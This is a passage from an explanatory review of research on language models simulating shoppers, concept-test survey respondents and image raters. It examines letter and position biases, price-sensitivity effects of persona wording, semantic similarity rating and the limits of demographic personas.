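A higher hit rate does not always mean a more realistic basket. A basket containing only the household's most frequent purchase would score highest, but few people shop that way. The language model did better than the rate list on other measures. About 62% of the products in its baskets were ones the household had bought before, compared with 70% in real baskets and 53% for the rate list. Its trips were also harder than the rate list's for a trained classifier to distinguish from real ones.

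Much of that realism comes from calibration. In Lee's report, the classifier scored 0.80 to 0.84 before calibration and 0.56 to 0.62 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.52 on two sets of real receipts from the same household.

The age-group personas offer some evidence that the model has information about households that the purchase rates leave out. When the model added a category that nobody had suggested, the household bought that category on 16.6% of its later trips, compared with 13.6% for other categories that were equally popular overall. The difference is small, but it appeared in both panels.

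The model's responses to special occasions fit the same pattern. Its general knowledge is useful where a retailer has no figures, but it tends to reproduce good figures imprecisely. Given only a description such as "Sunday with a big game", the synthetic shoppers changed their baskets in ways that correlated 0.43 with 54 real effects of occasions such as weekends, seasons and sports broadcasts. The rule-based shopper cannot read descriptions, so it did not respond. When Kim, Baek and Lee supplied both with measured effects, the correlation was 0.72 for the language model and 0.90 for the rule-based shopper.

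### Are the predicted group gaps real?

Kim, Baek and Lee measured group gaps as the difference between a category's share of a group's purchases and its share of all purchases. If cereal makes up 4% of all purchases but 6% of those by households with children, the gap is two percentage points. They calculated these gaps by age, income, children, household size and marital status for both real and synthetic baskets, then correlated the two sets.

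The correlations were 0.30 and 0.25 in the two panels, against 0.13 for the regression. The paper's abstract accurately describes this as twice as strong as a trained regression, but the regression is a weak baseline. Its estimates for every group came from 383 households, while a supermarket with a loyalty card could train on many thousands. The average rates for each age group, without a language model or information about income or children, gave a correlation of 0.16.

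A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation in group gaps (0.30² = 0.09), and one of 0.25 for about 6%. Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the real data, since each group contains few households. Replaying real past trips gives a correlation of 0.52, or 27% of the variation, which is a rough guide to what an excellent method could achieve. The synthetic shoppers accounted for about 30% as much variation as the replayed trips.

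The figures are correlations, so they also cannot rule out amplification. The slope of the synthetic gaps against the real ones would show whether it occurs, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports that slope.

Sizes are reported for a few individual gaps. Low-income households devote 1.16 times as large a share of their purchases to store brands as high-income households do. When only the description conveyed income, synthetic shoppers produced ratios of 1.10 and 1.12, or between 60% and 75% of the true gap. In Taiwan, shoppers from further away buy 1.33 times as many items per visit as people from the neighbourhood, and the synthetic ratio was 1.30. The synthetic shoppers exaggerated neither gap. Two gaps are too few to establish that the estimates for the hundred or more gaps used in the correlation are similarly accurate, but they show that a model can make a sensible estimate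 from a written description.

This is better than some earlier marketing research would suggest. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which GPT could not meaningfully reflect the differing preferences of demographic groups. But the tasks differ, because here the model started from real purchase rates for the right age group, and many differences in grocery shopping come from need rather than taste. Families with babies, for example, need nappies.

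The models may also have been trained on analyses of these datasets, since all six are public and the Taiwanese receipts date from 2000 and 2001. *Beyond Averages* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models against unreleased data from a 2010 consumer experiment. Memorisation seems an unlikely explanation for the Taiwanese result, since anyone could guess that people who travel further buy more at once, but it is hard to rule out for the American results.

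### A stereotype that matches the data

For the Russian test, Kim, Baek and Lee told the model only a customer's age and sex. In the X5 records, men and middle-aged customers buy alcohol more often than others, and the synthetic shoppers reproduced this pattern with a correlation of 0.56 across 12 groups. The age pattern from the US data, which doesn't record sex, gave a correlation of 0.03.

The model was given only group membership, so this is a stereotype in the everyday sense, and it is broadly true. It could reasonably help a retailer guess which of two new shops will sell more beer, but deciding how much to order requires knowing the size of the gap, which the paper does not report.

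A difference between groups supports few conclusions about any one customer. Suppose, with invented figures, that men buy alcohol on 12% of trips and women on 6%. A man is then twice as likely to buy it on a given trip, but the best guess for either sex is still that they won't. An app that opened with a whisky offer for every 50-year-old man would be using a real difference between groups to target people who mostly don't fit it.

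This weakness is common to demographic personas. *RealCompanion* (2026) cites a finding that demographic attributes explain only about 1.5% of the variance in how similarly two people respond. A few of a customer's own receipts would probably be a better guide than his demographics to whether he drinks alcohol.

The alcohol result is also weaker evidence than it looks on its own, because it is the best of three comparisons for the same Russian customers. The main text mentions only alcohol, and the other two are in the appendix. For the number of items per trip, the synthetic shoppers' correlation with the real groups was 0.20, compared with 0.77 for the American age pattern. For the retailer's own brands, the synthetic shoppers' correlation was −0.81, meaning that the groups that bought more own-brand goods in the simulation tended to buy fewer in reality.

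The own-brand result is a clear case of a false gap, and a designer who read that a certain age group favours cheap own-brand goods would have no reason to doubt it. The language model may not be the only source of the error, because the rule-based shopper scored −0.67 with the same persona in the same American store. Something in the set-up may have pushed both of them the wrong way. Whatever the cause, a retailer using the tool in a new country would get the answers about alcohol and own brands in the same format, with nothing to mark the second as wrong.

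### Separating the product from its letter and its place

In the second experiment, ShelfSight, a model sees a picture of 12 products, labeled A to L, on four shelves and replies with the letter of the one it would put in its basket. The experiment uses no households, and the prompt describes the shopper only as someone looking for, say, a soft drink, so this is close to a persona-free baseline.

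If the model picks the cola at the top left, labelled A, the choice may reflect a preference for cola, for the top left corner or for the letter A. To separate these, Kim, Baek and Lee rearranged the same product pictures 12 times, so that every product appeared in every position exactly once. They also used three letter orders, one running from A at the top left to L at the bottom right, one reversed and one random. A model that prefers cola will keep choosing it when its position and letter change, instead of switching to whichever product is now labelled A.

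They then fitted a standard choice formula, in which each option has a score made of three parts:

score = label effect + position effect + product effect

share of an option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all 12 options

The label and position terms are the answer effects, and the product term is what a market researcher wants to know.

All three hosted models favoured the letter A. It multiplied the odds of a choice by 2.3 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 3.5 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 8.8 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with an average letter in the same place. On a shelf of 12 equally liked products, each should get 1/12 of the choices, or about 8%. If A multiplies the odds by 8.8, the product labelled A gets 8.8 / (8.8 + 11), or about 44%. A company that tested a new pack under the letter A could easily mistake this effect for a strong preference for the pack.

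The letter can distort group gaps too. Suppose one group likes a certain product three times as much as each of the other 11, while a second group likes all 12 equally. Applying the formula with GPT-6 Luna's preference for A gives these shares for the product:

| Where the letter A is | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for any letter | 21% | 8% | 13 points |
| On this product | 71% | 44% | 26 points |
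| On another product | 14% | 5% | 9 points |

Each group's tastes are the same in every row, but the measured gap between the groups ranges from 9 to 26 points. A researcher could mistake the second row for amplification of the difference between groups and the third for a reduction. The log-odds ratio avoids this problem because the odds differ by a factor of three in every row. This works only if both groups see the same letters in the same places. Otherwise, the letters can produce a gap between groups with identical tastes.

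The effect comes mostly from the letter A. When the labels ran from M to X, the first letter gained far less. Avoiding A is therefore an easy precaution, though it does not address the effect of position.

### The top of the picture

On shelves with product photographs, moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.9 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 2.0 for GPT-6 Luna (a very uncertain estimate) and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 5.5. In the eye-tracking study that Kim, Baek and Lee use for comparison, the top shelf raised people's choices from 7.9% to 8.8%, a factor of 1.1 that was not statistically significant. Pierre Chandon, who led that study, put the gain at about 20% in an interview with INSEAD Knowledge, still far below the models' figures.

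Real shoppers may favour some shelves because they are easier to see or reach. To test whether the models do the same, the researchers turned the pictures upside down but kept the letters upright. Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 then preferred the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given the four shelves as separate pictures in random order, it favoured whichever came first. These two models respond to the order of the input rather than to anything about shelves. GPT-6 Luna's preference was split between the top of the picture and the physical top shelf.

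This matters for the main use that Intellicia and others propose, which is testing shop layouts before moving shelves. When a simulated shopper prefers the upper shelves, its agreement with what shop managers believe is largely a coincidence here.

Position also affects choices on web pages where the products have no letter labels. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which an AI agent sees eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. They randomised the products' positions and also varied prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when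 it was in the middle of the top row.

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, placing a product in the top row raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. The effect persisted both when the agents were told to ignore position and when they received a plain text list without pictures. An update to Gemini reversed the model's slight preference for the bottom row. A company that repeated a simulated study after such an update might wrongly conclude that consumer taste had changed.

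Models seem to be more influenced by an answer's letter or position when they have little else to go on. In ShelfSight, Qwen3.8-Flash's bias toward the letter A, measured in odds, was about six times as strong with blank grey packs as with product photographs. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shoppers, reports that agents chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% where the products gave them little reason to prefer either. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an older open model, picked A nearly three times as often as it should have on hard visual questions, regardless of where A appeared.

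When Kim, Baek and Lee replaced "a soft drink" with a need that only one product meets, such as something to check for a fever, the models chose correctly on 90% to 96% of shelves. Most product research is more like the soft drink request. Knowing that a persona is 68 and likes gardening doesn't settle which of 12 soft drinks they would choose, so the letter and the position can easily determine the model's choice.

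### Removing the answer effects

To correct for these effects, Kim, Baek and Lee estimate them on some product categories and subtract them from the model's answers on others:

corrected preference = log(share) − label effect − position effect

In the example of 12 equally liked products, the one labelled A has a share of 44%, whose logarithm is −0.81. Subtracting the label effect, log(8.8) or 2.17, gives a corrected figure of −2.98. The other products each have a share of about 5% and no label effect in this simplified case, so their figure is also about −2.98, and all 12 products are tied after the correction.

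The correction helps in practice, but not dramatically. On real shelf photographs, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the first letter 37.3% of the time, and the correction cut this to 10.0%, close to the 9.0% expected from an even choice. For this test, the researchers estimated the effects from copies of other photographs in which they had painted the labelled products grey. Effects estimated on the artificial shelves cut the share only to 24.1%, so a company would need to repeat the estimation for each type of picture. GPT-6 Luna's bias also changed with the type of picture, favouring the top of the artificial shelves but the bottom of real photographs. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a valid answer on fewer than one in five real photographs, so the researchers left it out of that test.

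The correction also improved product rankings for two of the models. With 12 answers per shelf, it raised the rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.54 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 0.44 to 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna. With six answers, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.03. Claude's larger gain at 12 is mostly because simple counting did worse with 12 answers than with six, which is odd and suggests that chance played a part. For Qwen3.8-Flash, which reports probabilities, the correlation stayed at 0.56, although its top-ranked product matched the reference more often.

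The reference in these tests is the model's own product preferences, estimated from other pictures of the same products. A better score therefore means that the model's choices are more consistent across pictures. Kim, Baek and Lee did not ask people to choose from the ShelfSight shelves, so a corrected ranking could be perfectly stable and still look nothing like shoppers' preferences. The paper's final claim, that corrected choices "reflect product preferences", is true of the model's preferences but has not been tested against people's.

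Corrections of this kind have had similarly mixed results in other research. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested seven multimodal models and found that reversing the list of options changed between 3.5% and 36% of answers on most datasets. Averaging over rotated lists made answers more stable, but whether they also became more accurate depended on the model family. For a company with a modest budget, the simplest approach is still to show every product in every position under different letters and average the results, which takes more queries but needs no formula.

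### What "a tight budget" does to a shopper

Kim, Baek and Lee also tested how the models respond to price. The usual measure is elasticity, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Its mean across 1,851 published estimates for brands is −2.62.

In the simulated store, where every shopper has a budget, the elasticity was −1.09. This falls within the range the researchers consider realistic, −0.70 to −2.62, but that range is wide enough to support very different pricing decisions. When whole categories changed price, the elasticity was −0.21, weaker than any of the real estimates they cite.

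ShelfSight gives a cleaner test because it changes only the prompt. None of the three models responded clearly to price when simulating an ordinary shopper, although they could read the price tags almost perfectly. When "on a tight budget" was added to the shopper's description, price elasticity was −2.28 for Qwen3.8-Flash, −2.69 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and −5.64 for GPT-6 Luna.

The paper presents the first two figures as a success because they are close to the human average. But that average covers all shoppers, and a simulated budget shopper should be compared with real people on tight budgets. It is also strange that the simulated ordinary shopper ignores price altogether. The models seem to treat price as a concern only for people described as short of money, which looks more like a caricature than a graded difference between richer and poorer customers. GPT-6 Luna's budget shopper is more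 than twice as sensitive to price as the average real shopper.

Allouah and colleagues found a similar effect with a more direct instruction. When they told their agents to prioritise price and ignore position, Claude Sonnet 4 responded about three times as strongly to price, and GPT-4.1 nearly six times. A short phrase in a prompt can evidently change a model's choices much more than the corresponding fact would change a person's. Designers who add "cost-conscious" to a persona as a minor detail may get a simulated shopper that chooses almost entirely on price.

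Even when a simulated shopper's price elasticity is realistic, its individual choices often don't look human. In a further test, two identical packs sat side by side, one at 0.8 times the list price and the other at 1.25 times, so the more expensive pack cost 56% more. As a budget shopper, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the cheaper pack in only 58.7% of its choices between the two. With an elasticity of −2.28, the choice formula predicts about 75%, and a person on a tight budget who noticed the price tags would presumably choose the cheaper pack nearly every time.

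### Pictures and names

Kim, Baek and Lee argue that synthetic shoppers need to see the shelf because text leaves out what a pack looks like. As evidence, they compared the models' preferences when shown photographs of 12 products with their preferences when given only a list of the product names. After allowing for random noise, the two sets of preferences correlated between 0.56 and 0.60, so they share only about a third of their variation. Moving the camera or rewording the question made much less difference, with most correlations above 0.9.

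The photographs clearly affect the models' choices, but it is hard to isolate how much of the effect comes from the packaging. When the models saw the same photographs without letters and replied with a product's name, their preferences correlated with the original ones at 0.46 for Qwen3.8-Flash, 0.61 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.72 for Claude Haiku 5.5. For Qwen3.8-Flash, changing the form of the answer altered the ranking more than removing every picture did.

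A yellow frame around a product multiplied its share of choices by between 4.4 and 5.8, far more than making the pack about 30% larger did. The models have probably learned to treat a frame as singling something out, as it does in an annotated screenshot. A brand that tested a pack with a bold yellow border on simulated shoppers might therefore see a large gain that would not appear among real ones.

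The choice between photographs and text matters to anyone testing a new product because the two can produce different winners. One reason to prefer photographs in principle is that they contain more of what a shopper would see. But without human choices from the same shelves, we don't know which version comes closer to real customers' tastes.

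## Simulated survey respondents rating new product concepts

Companies have no purchase records for a product that does not exist yet, so they ask people about it. In a concept test, each participant sees a slide describing the product, often with a picture, and rates how likely they would be to buy it, usually from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Market researchers call this rating purchase intent and use its average to decide which ideas to develop. Some researchers now show the same slides to language models.

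### Early work on willingness to pay

Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023) tried something similar with prices in *Using LLMs for Market Research*. They used conjoint analysis, in which respondents choose between versions of a product that differ in features and price. If buyers are evenly split between a laptop and a version with more storage that costs $100 more, the extra storage is worth about $100 to them, an amount called their willingness to pay.

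*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) summarises the laptop results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 put the value of storage and memory at 64% to 90% of the human figures, but overestimated the value of a built-in projector about threefold. Training the model further on human survey answers (fine-tuning) removed much of that error, and estimates from the later GPT-4o were similar to people's.

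However, Brand and colleagues found no similar improvement for new product categories or for differences between customer segments. A company planning a new kind of product for a particular group needs improvement in both. The researchers recommend using language models to supplement human studies, preferably where survey data from the same category and population already exist.

### Fifty-seven surveys of personal care products

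*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 concept tests from a large personal care company. Each test had between 150 and 400 American participants, for a total of about 9,300. Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs and two for Colgate-Palmolive, and the paper lists no outside funder. PyMC Labs promotes the method in talks that include a product demonstration, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

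Every human participant had a synthetic counterpart with the same demographics. Most surveys included age, gender and region, fewer included income, and only nine included ethnicity. The personas did not include behaviour, such as which toothpaste the person already used. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old models, received each concept either as an image of the slide or as plain text.

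When Maier and colleagues first asked the models for a single number, the models usually replied 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, whereas most people had answered 4 or 5. Prompting the models to use the top of the scale made the distribution of answers slightly more realistic but made the ranking of products worse.

A single-digit rating also loses information. Someone who would "probably" buy a product if it weren't too expensive could reasonably choose 3, 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore let the model answer in words and convert its answer into probabilities, a method they call semantic similarity rating.

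### From a sentence to five probabilities

The model first writes a short reply as the persona. A second model then converts the reply and five anchor statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Each anchor statement corresponds to one rating, from very unlikely to buy to very likely to buy. Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction of the reply's embedding matches that of each anchor's, and it equals 1 when the directions are the same.

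The five similarities are usually close together, so the method subtracts the lowest from all of them before turning them into probabilities:

probability of a rating = (its similarity − lowest similarity) / sum of these differences over all five ratings

Suppose a persona writes, "I'd probably try it, though it sounds a bit expensive." With invented similarities, the calculation is:

| Rating | Similarity to anchor | After subtracting 0.62 | Probability |
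|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.211 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.316 |

The average rating is 3.9. Without the subtraction, every rating would have a probability between 0.18 and 0.22, and the average would be 3.1 even though the reply is plainly favourable. Maier and colleagues repeat the calculation with six sets of anchors and average the results.

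The similarity score is 1 minus the largest difference between people and the model in the share of answers at or below any given rating, so a score of 1 means the distributions are identical. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 with direct numerical ratings to 0.88 with semantic similarity rating, and Gemini's rose from 0.39 to 0.80.

The totals do improve, but this is weak evidence that the simulated people differ from one another as real people do. Suppose 200 synthetic consumers all wrote the sentence above. Their combined ratings would still range from 2 to 5, because the formula spreads each reply over several ratings. If 4%, 6%, 17%, 32% and 41% of real respondents chose 1 to 5 (also invented), the similarity between the synthetic and real ratings would be 0.91, higher than GPT-4o's actual score.

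Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the conversion step separately, using a slightly different formula. He checked whether the method recovered the known ratings of 69 written answers. It was exactly right for about two thirds and within one point for 91%. It got seven of eight right on purchase intent but only three of nine on importance.

The wording of the anchors mattered most. In a pilot with 17 answers, replacing formal statements like "I am very dissatisfied" with everyday descriptions of a bad experience raised exact matches from 53% to 82%. Asking a language model to rate the text was even more accurate, at 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 83% for GPT-4o. Vera Pichardo values semantic similarity rating mainly because it prevents a model from rating its own answers.

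### How closely the rankings matched

A company choosing between concepts cares most about how they rank. Maier and colleagues correlated the average human and synthetic ratings across the 57 products, but the human averages were all close to 4, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.2. Differences that small partly reflect who happened to take part, so even a second human survey would not reproduce the ranking exactly.

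To allow for this, they randomly split each survey's participants into two halves 2,000 times, each time correlating the halves' average ratings across products. They then divided the average correlation between synthetic and human halves by the average correlation between human halves. Each cell below shows the result, which they call correlation attainment, as a percentage, with the similarity of the distributions in brackets.

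| How the model answered | GPT-4o, image | GPT-4o, text | Gemini, image | Gemini, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 1 to 5 | 82% (0.26) | 90% (0.36) | 80% (0.39) | 68% (0.45) |
| In words, then rated by the same model | 85% (0.72) | 69% (0.64) | 92% (0.59) | 74% (0.62) |
| In words, semantic similarity rating | 90% (0.88) | 83% (0.84) | 91% (0.80) | 73% (0.80) |
| Same, without demographics | – | 47% (0.91) | 16% (0.91) | 57% (0.91) |

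The headline result is GPT-4o's 90% in the third row. PyMC Labs' event listing describes this as "up to 90% accuracy", which is wrong. The plain correlation with the human averages was 0.72, so the synthetic ratings accounted for about half of the variation between products.

A forecast can also score above the human benchmark. If two halves of the human panel correlate at 0.75, a perfect forecast with no random error would correlate at about 0.87 with either half, because only the human half would be noisy. That is an attainment of 115%. It is fairer to say that the synthetic panel predicted the human ranking nearly as well as another panel of 75 to 200 people would have, which is still impressive for a method that takes minutes.

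The table also shows that semantic similarity rating contributes less to the ranking than the paper's title suggests. GPT-4o ranked products just as well when it read the text and gave only a number, although the distribution of its ratings was unrealistic. Gemini ranked them slightly better when it rated its own replies than with semantic similarity rating. The method's consistent advantage is that it produces more realistic distributions.

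When the personas included demographics and the models answered in words, showing the slide as an image instead of text improved the ranking. Maier and colleagues describe the loss from using text as mild, but for Gemini it was 18 percentage points. The image contained all the text, plus the layout and often an illustration, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered.

A further comparison used LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, trained on about half the surveys and tested on the rest. It reached 65%, against 88% for semantic similarity rating on the same test. But LightGBM was given only each concept's product category, price tier and source, not its description, so it could not distinguish a good idea from a bad one when all three matched. The comparison shows that the language models extract useful information from the slides, but not that they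 beat a trained model with the same information.

Maier and colleagues also stress that their method needs no training data. But they adjusted the anchor statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the scores do not come from strictly held-out products. They acknowledge that performance on other surveys is uncertain.

The models' average ratings also varied more across products than people's did, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for Gemini. Maier and colleagues see a possible benefit, since human participants tend to be polite about everything and a wider spread could make weak concepts easier to spot. That would require the models to be right about which products are weak, which can't be determined from ratings alone but could be checked against purchase records once the products were on sale.

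### What the demographic attributes added

Removing the demographic attributes gives something close to a persona-free baseline. Without them, both models gave nearly every product a favorable rating. Their average ratings and distributions came closer to people's, but their rankings became much worse. A company that checked only the distribution would have chosen the version that was worse at telling products apart.

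Maier and colleagues conclude that without a sufficiently detailed persona, the models rate products favourably and rely too little on the concept. This fits the data, although the size of the effect depends on the scoring method. For Gemini with images, attainment fell from 91% to 16% under semantic similarity rating, but only from 92% to 64% when Gemini rated its own replies. Those replies evidently still contained information about the products that the similarity calculation did not capture.

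It is also unclear whether the personas had to match the participants who rated each concept. Each concept had its own participants, so if one survey included more people with money problems, their personas could have helped the model predict a lower average. Or any varied set of personas might have made the model more critical and brought out differences between concepts. Giving each concept the personas from another survey would distinguish these explanations, but Maier and colleagues did not try it.

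The group averages are more informative about which attributes the models used. Among human participants, purchase intent was highest in middle age. GPT-4o reproduced the lower intent of both younger and older participants. Gemini reproduced it for younger participants, but its simulated older consumers were as keen to buy as its middle-aged ones.

Participants had reported their income by choosing one of six statements, four of which described trouble with money. People who chose one of those four gave lower ratings, and so did both models when the persona included such a statement. GPT-4o's ratings fell especially sharply for the statement that described the person as being "in danger", perhaps because of that phrase. As with the shoppers on "a tight budget", the wording of the persona may have affected the model more than the circumstances themselves affected people.

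The models reproduced differences by gender and region less well, but these attributes had little influence on either human or model ratings. Maier and colleagues also report that patterns by ethnicity did not replicate consistently, and they advise interpreting any subgroup result from a synthetic panel cautiously.

### Matching an age group's average is not knowing its taste

The age and income results combine ratings of all 57 products. They show that a model can predict which groups are generally more enthusiastic, but they don't show that it knows which products each group prefers. The following invented ratings illustrate the difference:

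| | Product A | Product B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Older people | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Younger synthetic consumers | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Older synthetic consumers | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

The model gets both age groups' averages exactly right. It also gets the average for each product right, 3.9 for A and 3.7 for B. But it predicts that older people prefer A, when they clearly prefer B. It has learned only that A is more popular and that younger people give higher ratings.

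A direct test would calculate the gap between age groups for each product, then compare the 57 human gaps with the 57 synthetic ones. Maier and colleagues have the data for this test but do not report one. Each survey had only 150 to 400 participants, so the human gaps would be noisy, and the comparison would have to allow for chance in the same way as the product ranking. Until someone runs this test, these results are not a sound basis for deciding which toothpaste suits older customers.

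Surveys on other subjects give some reason to expect errors in simulated product ratings. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models demographic personas and compared their answers about social attitudes and values with those of real respondents. The models exaggerated the gaps between segments by a factor of two to four. In a simulated targeting decision, they would have led a team to target the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. More capable models did no better. The errors may be smaller for products, since toothpaste is less closely tied to identity than politics or religion, but the study shows that simulated answers can match real ones well overall and still be badly wrong about particular segments.

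Tigre and Souto distinguish two causes of such errors, which need different remedies. If a synthetic panel contains too many young city dwellers, a researcher can give them less weight. Reweighting won't help if the model overstates how much young city dwellers want the product, so the researcher then needs answers from real ones. When Tigre and Souto compared paired human and model answers to pricing questions, they found no failure for the sample as a whole, but the results for specific subgroups fell outside the range they would trust.

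Correcting the overall average can increase the bias for a subgroup. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which a correction fitted to the whole population reduced the bias for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7% but increased it for women by 58.5%. A company that intends to make decisions about individual segments therefore has to calibrate and test each one separately.

### Sunscreen, noodles and grandmothers

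Other researchers have since tested semantic similarity rating and related methods on different products and in different countries. The most informative study for concept tests is a small one in India by Pandey and Jajoo (2026), *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*. They asked 94 women to rate and explain their ratings of three sunscreens: an Ayurvedic one for 499 rupees, one from a dermatologist for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. They then sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price, trust in the evidence and feel on the skin, each counting for or against buying.

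A regression predicted a woman's rating from her background, her sunscreen habits and the concept, with an average error of 0.86 points. Adding her own reasons reduced the error to 0.63, though part of that gain is expected because she wrote them just after giving the rating. On 30 difficult cases, the error was 1.76 points with no reasons, 1.28 with the women's own reasons, and 2.28 with reasons supplied by a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Only about a fifth of the model's reasons were ones the women had given.

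The simulated respondents' most common mistake was to repeat the selling points on the slide. For example, one woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, while a simulated respondent would tend to list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. Replies generated for semantic similarity rating often had the same problem. Maier and colleagues advertise that synthetic consumers give much richer feedback than people, who often write little more than "It's good". This problem weakens that benefit, because a detailed objection is useful to a designer only if customers share it.

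For products that people already know, *Beyond Averages* compared ten multimodal models with 52 young Koreans who had chosen among three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models gave numerical answers directly. The best model predicted how brand choices varied across the promotions with a correlation of 0.96. But the prompt included each respondent's own brand preferences as percentages, so the models did not have to infer taste from age or sex.

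The models were much worse at predicting whether people would buy noodles at all. Four of them predicted a purchase under every promotion, and none had a smaller error than a baseline that assumed the overall human purchase rate for every promotion. For the number of packs, the best model's distribution was off by an average of 1.5 packs, compared with 0.6 for a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every promotion. Adding a picture of the shelf made little difference, and asking the models to reason before answering made their answers less like people's.

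Open-ended questions have also produced mixed results. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (France and Albinsson, 2026) compared the associations that six models and 173 American students gave for five US cities. The broad topics overlapped substantially, but the style and variety of the answers differed. This suggests that models can list the themes respondents are likely to raise, which is useful when writing a questionnaire, but can't show how common each theme is.

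Besides stereotyping, models can also make the opposite error of ignoring real and important group differences. In Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*, Adriana Rocha, who runs companies in this field, describes a simulated 86-year-old grandmother in Peru who proposed using smartphone apps to budget and order groceries. Her real counterpart, aged 84, did not own a mobile phone. Few elderly Peruvians have internet access, and the model failed to reflect this. Removing age from the persona to avoid stereotyping would have made that failure more likely.

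Rocha recommends testing 100 concepts on synthetic consumers, checking the best ten with real people and launching three. The 57 surveys support the first step for familiar personal care products, which Maier and colleagues suspect the models learned about from many online reviews and discussions. Rocha's own evidence for that step is weaker, because it shows that her synthetic consumers expressed the personalities written into their prompts, with a correlation of 0.83, but not that they can pick the concepts people will like. A company could test the procedure cheaply by also showing real customers a few concepts that the synthetic panel rejected.

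## Personas judging photographs, paintings and interface designs

People choose a lamp or a phone case partly for its looks, and a retailer might hope to predict which look a customer prefers from their age or education. Several research groups have published large sets of image ratings that record who gave each rating, so researchers can compare simulated viewers with the people they imitate.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, used three of these datasets: PARA (2,000 photographs rated from 1 to 5), EVA (4,070 photographs, 0 to 10) and LAPIS (4,000 paintings, 0 to 100). Each image had 23 to 34 ratings on average. They wrote a persona for every rater from the facts on record. A typical PARA persona describes a woman aged 22 to 25 with a university education who is competent in art and a beginner at photography, and lists five personality scores. Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct,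 a small open model from Alibaba, then played each rater and rated the images that person had rated. It also rated every image without a persona.

The simulated viewers could agree with the real ones for reasons that have nothing to do with the personas. For each kind of agreement, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad therefore name a cheaper explanation and a comparison that would expose it:

| Agreement with people on | Cheaper explanation | Comparison |
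|---|---|---|
| One person's rating | A guess near the average does as well | Persona-free baseline; a regression on the profile alone |
| An image's average rating | The accuracy comes from calibration | Persona-free baseline with the same calibration |
| Group gaps | The model tracks the particular raters behind the personas, or one group simply rates everything higher | Other raters from the same groups; gaps after centring |
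| Comments that sound like the persona | The comments repeat the prompt | Comments without the persona's words |
| Useful advice for editing an image | Any advice works if one keeps the best of many edits | A fixed instruction with the same number of attempts |

### How little a profile reveals about one viewer

Before testing the model, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad asked how much anyone could learn from these profiles. They subtracted each image's average rating from every individual rating and tried to predict the differences. The table gives the share of the variation in these differences that each method explained beyond guessing the same number for everyone. The first two rows are for raters whose ratings were not used to fit the regression.

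| Predictor | PARA | EVA | LAPIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | −1.5% | −3.4% | −0.9% |
| Best single attribute | 0.4% (age) | none | 1.8% (interest in art) |
| The rater's own ratings of other images | 18% | 31% | 19% |

The negative figures mean that the full profile predicted less accurately than a constant. The regression fitted patterns among the raters in its training data that did not hold for new people.

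The last row reduces each person's ratings to one number, how far above or below the crowd they usually rate. Some of the 18% to 31% therefore reflects leniency rather than taste, since a lenient rater may like the same pictures as everyone else. The regressions also could not detect preferences for particular images, such as older viewers liking landscapes more and portraits less.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) gives better evidence about taste because it uses correlations within each person's ratings, which don't depend on how generously that person rates overall. Its model infers four numbers from some of a person's ratings and uses them to predict the rest. On LAPIS, a version that treated everyone alike correlated 0.43 with individual ratings. Using 20 of a person's own ratings raised the correlation by 0.09, and using 100 raised it by 0.12. The gains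 for photographs were much smaller.

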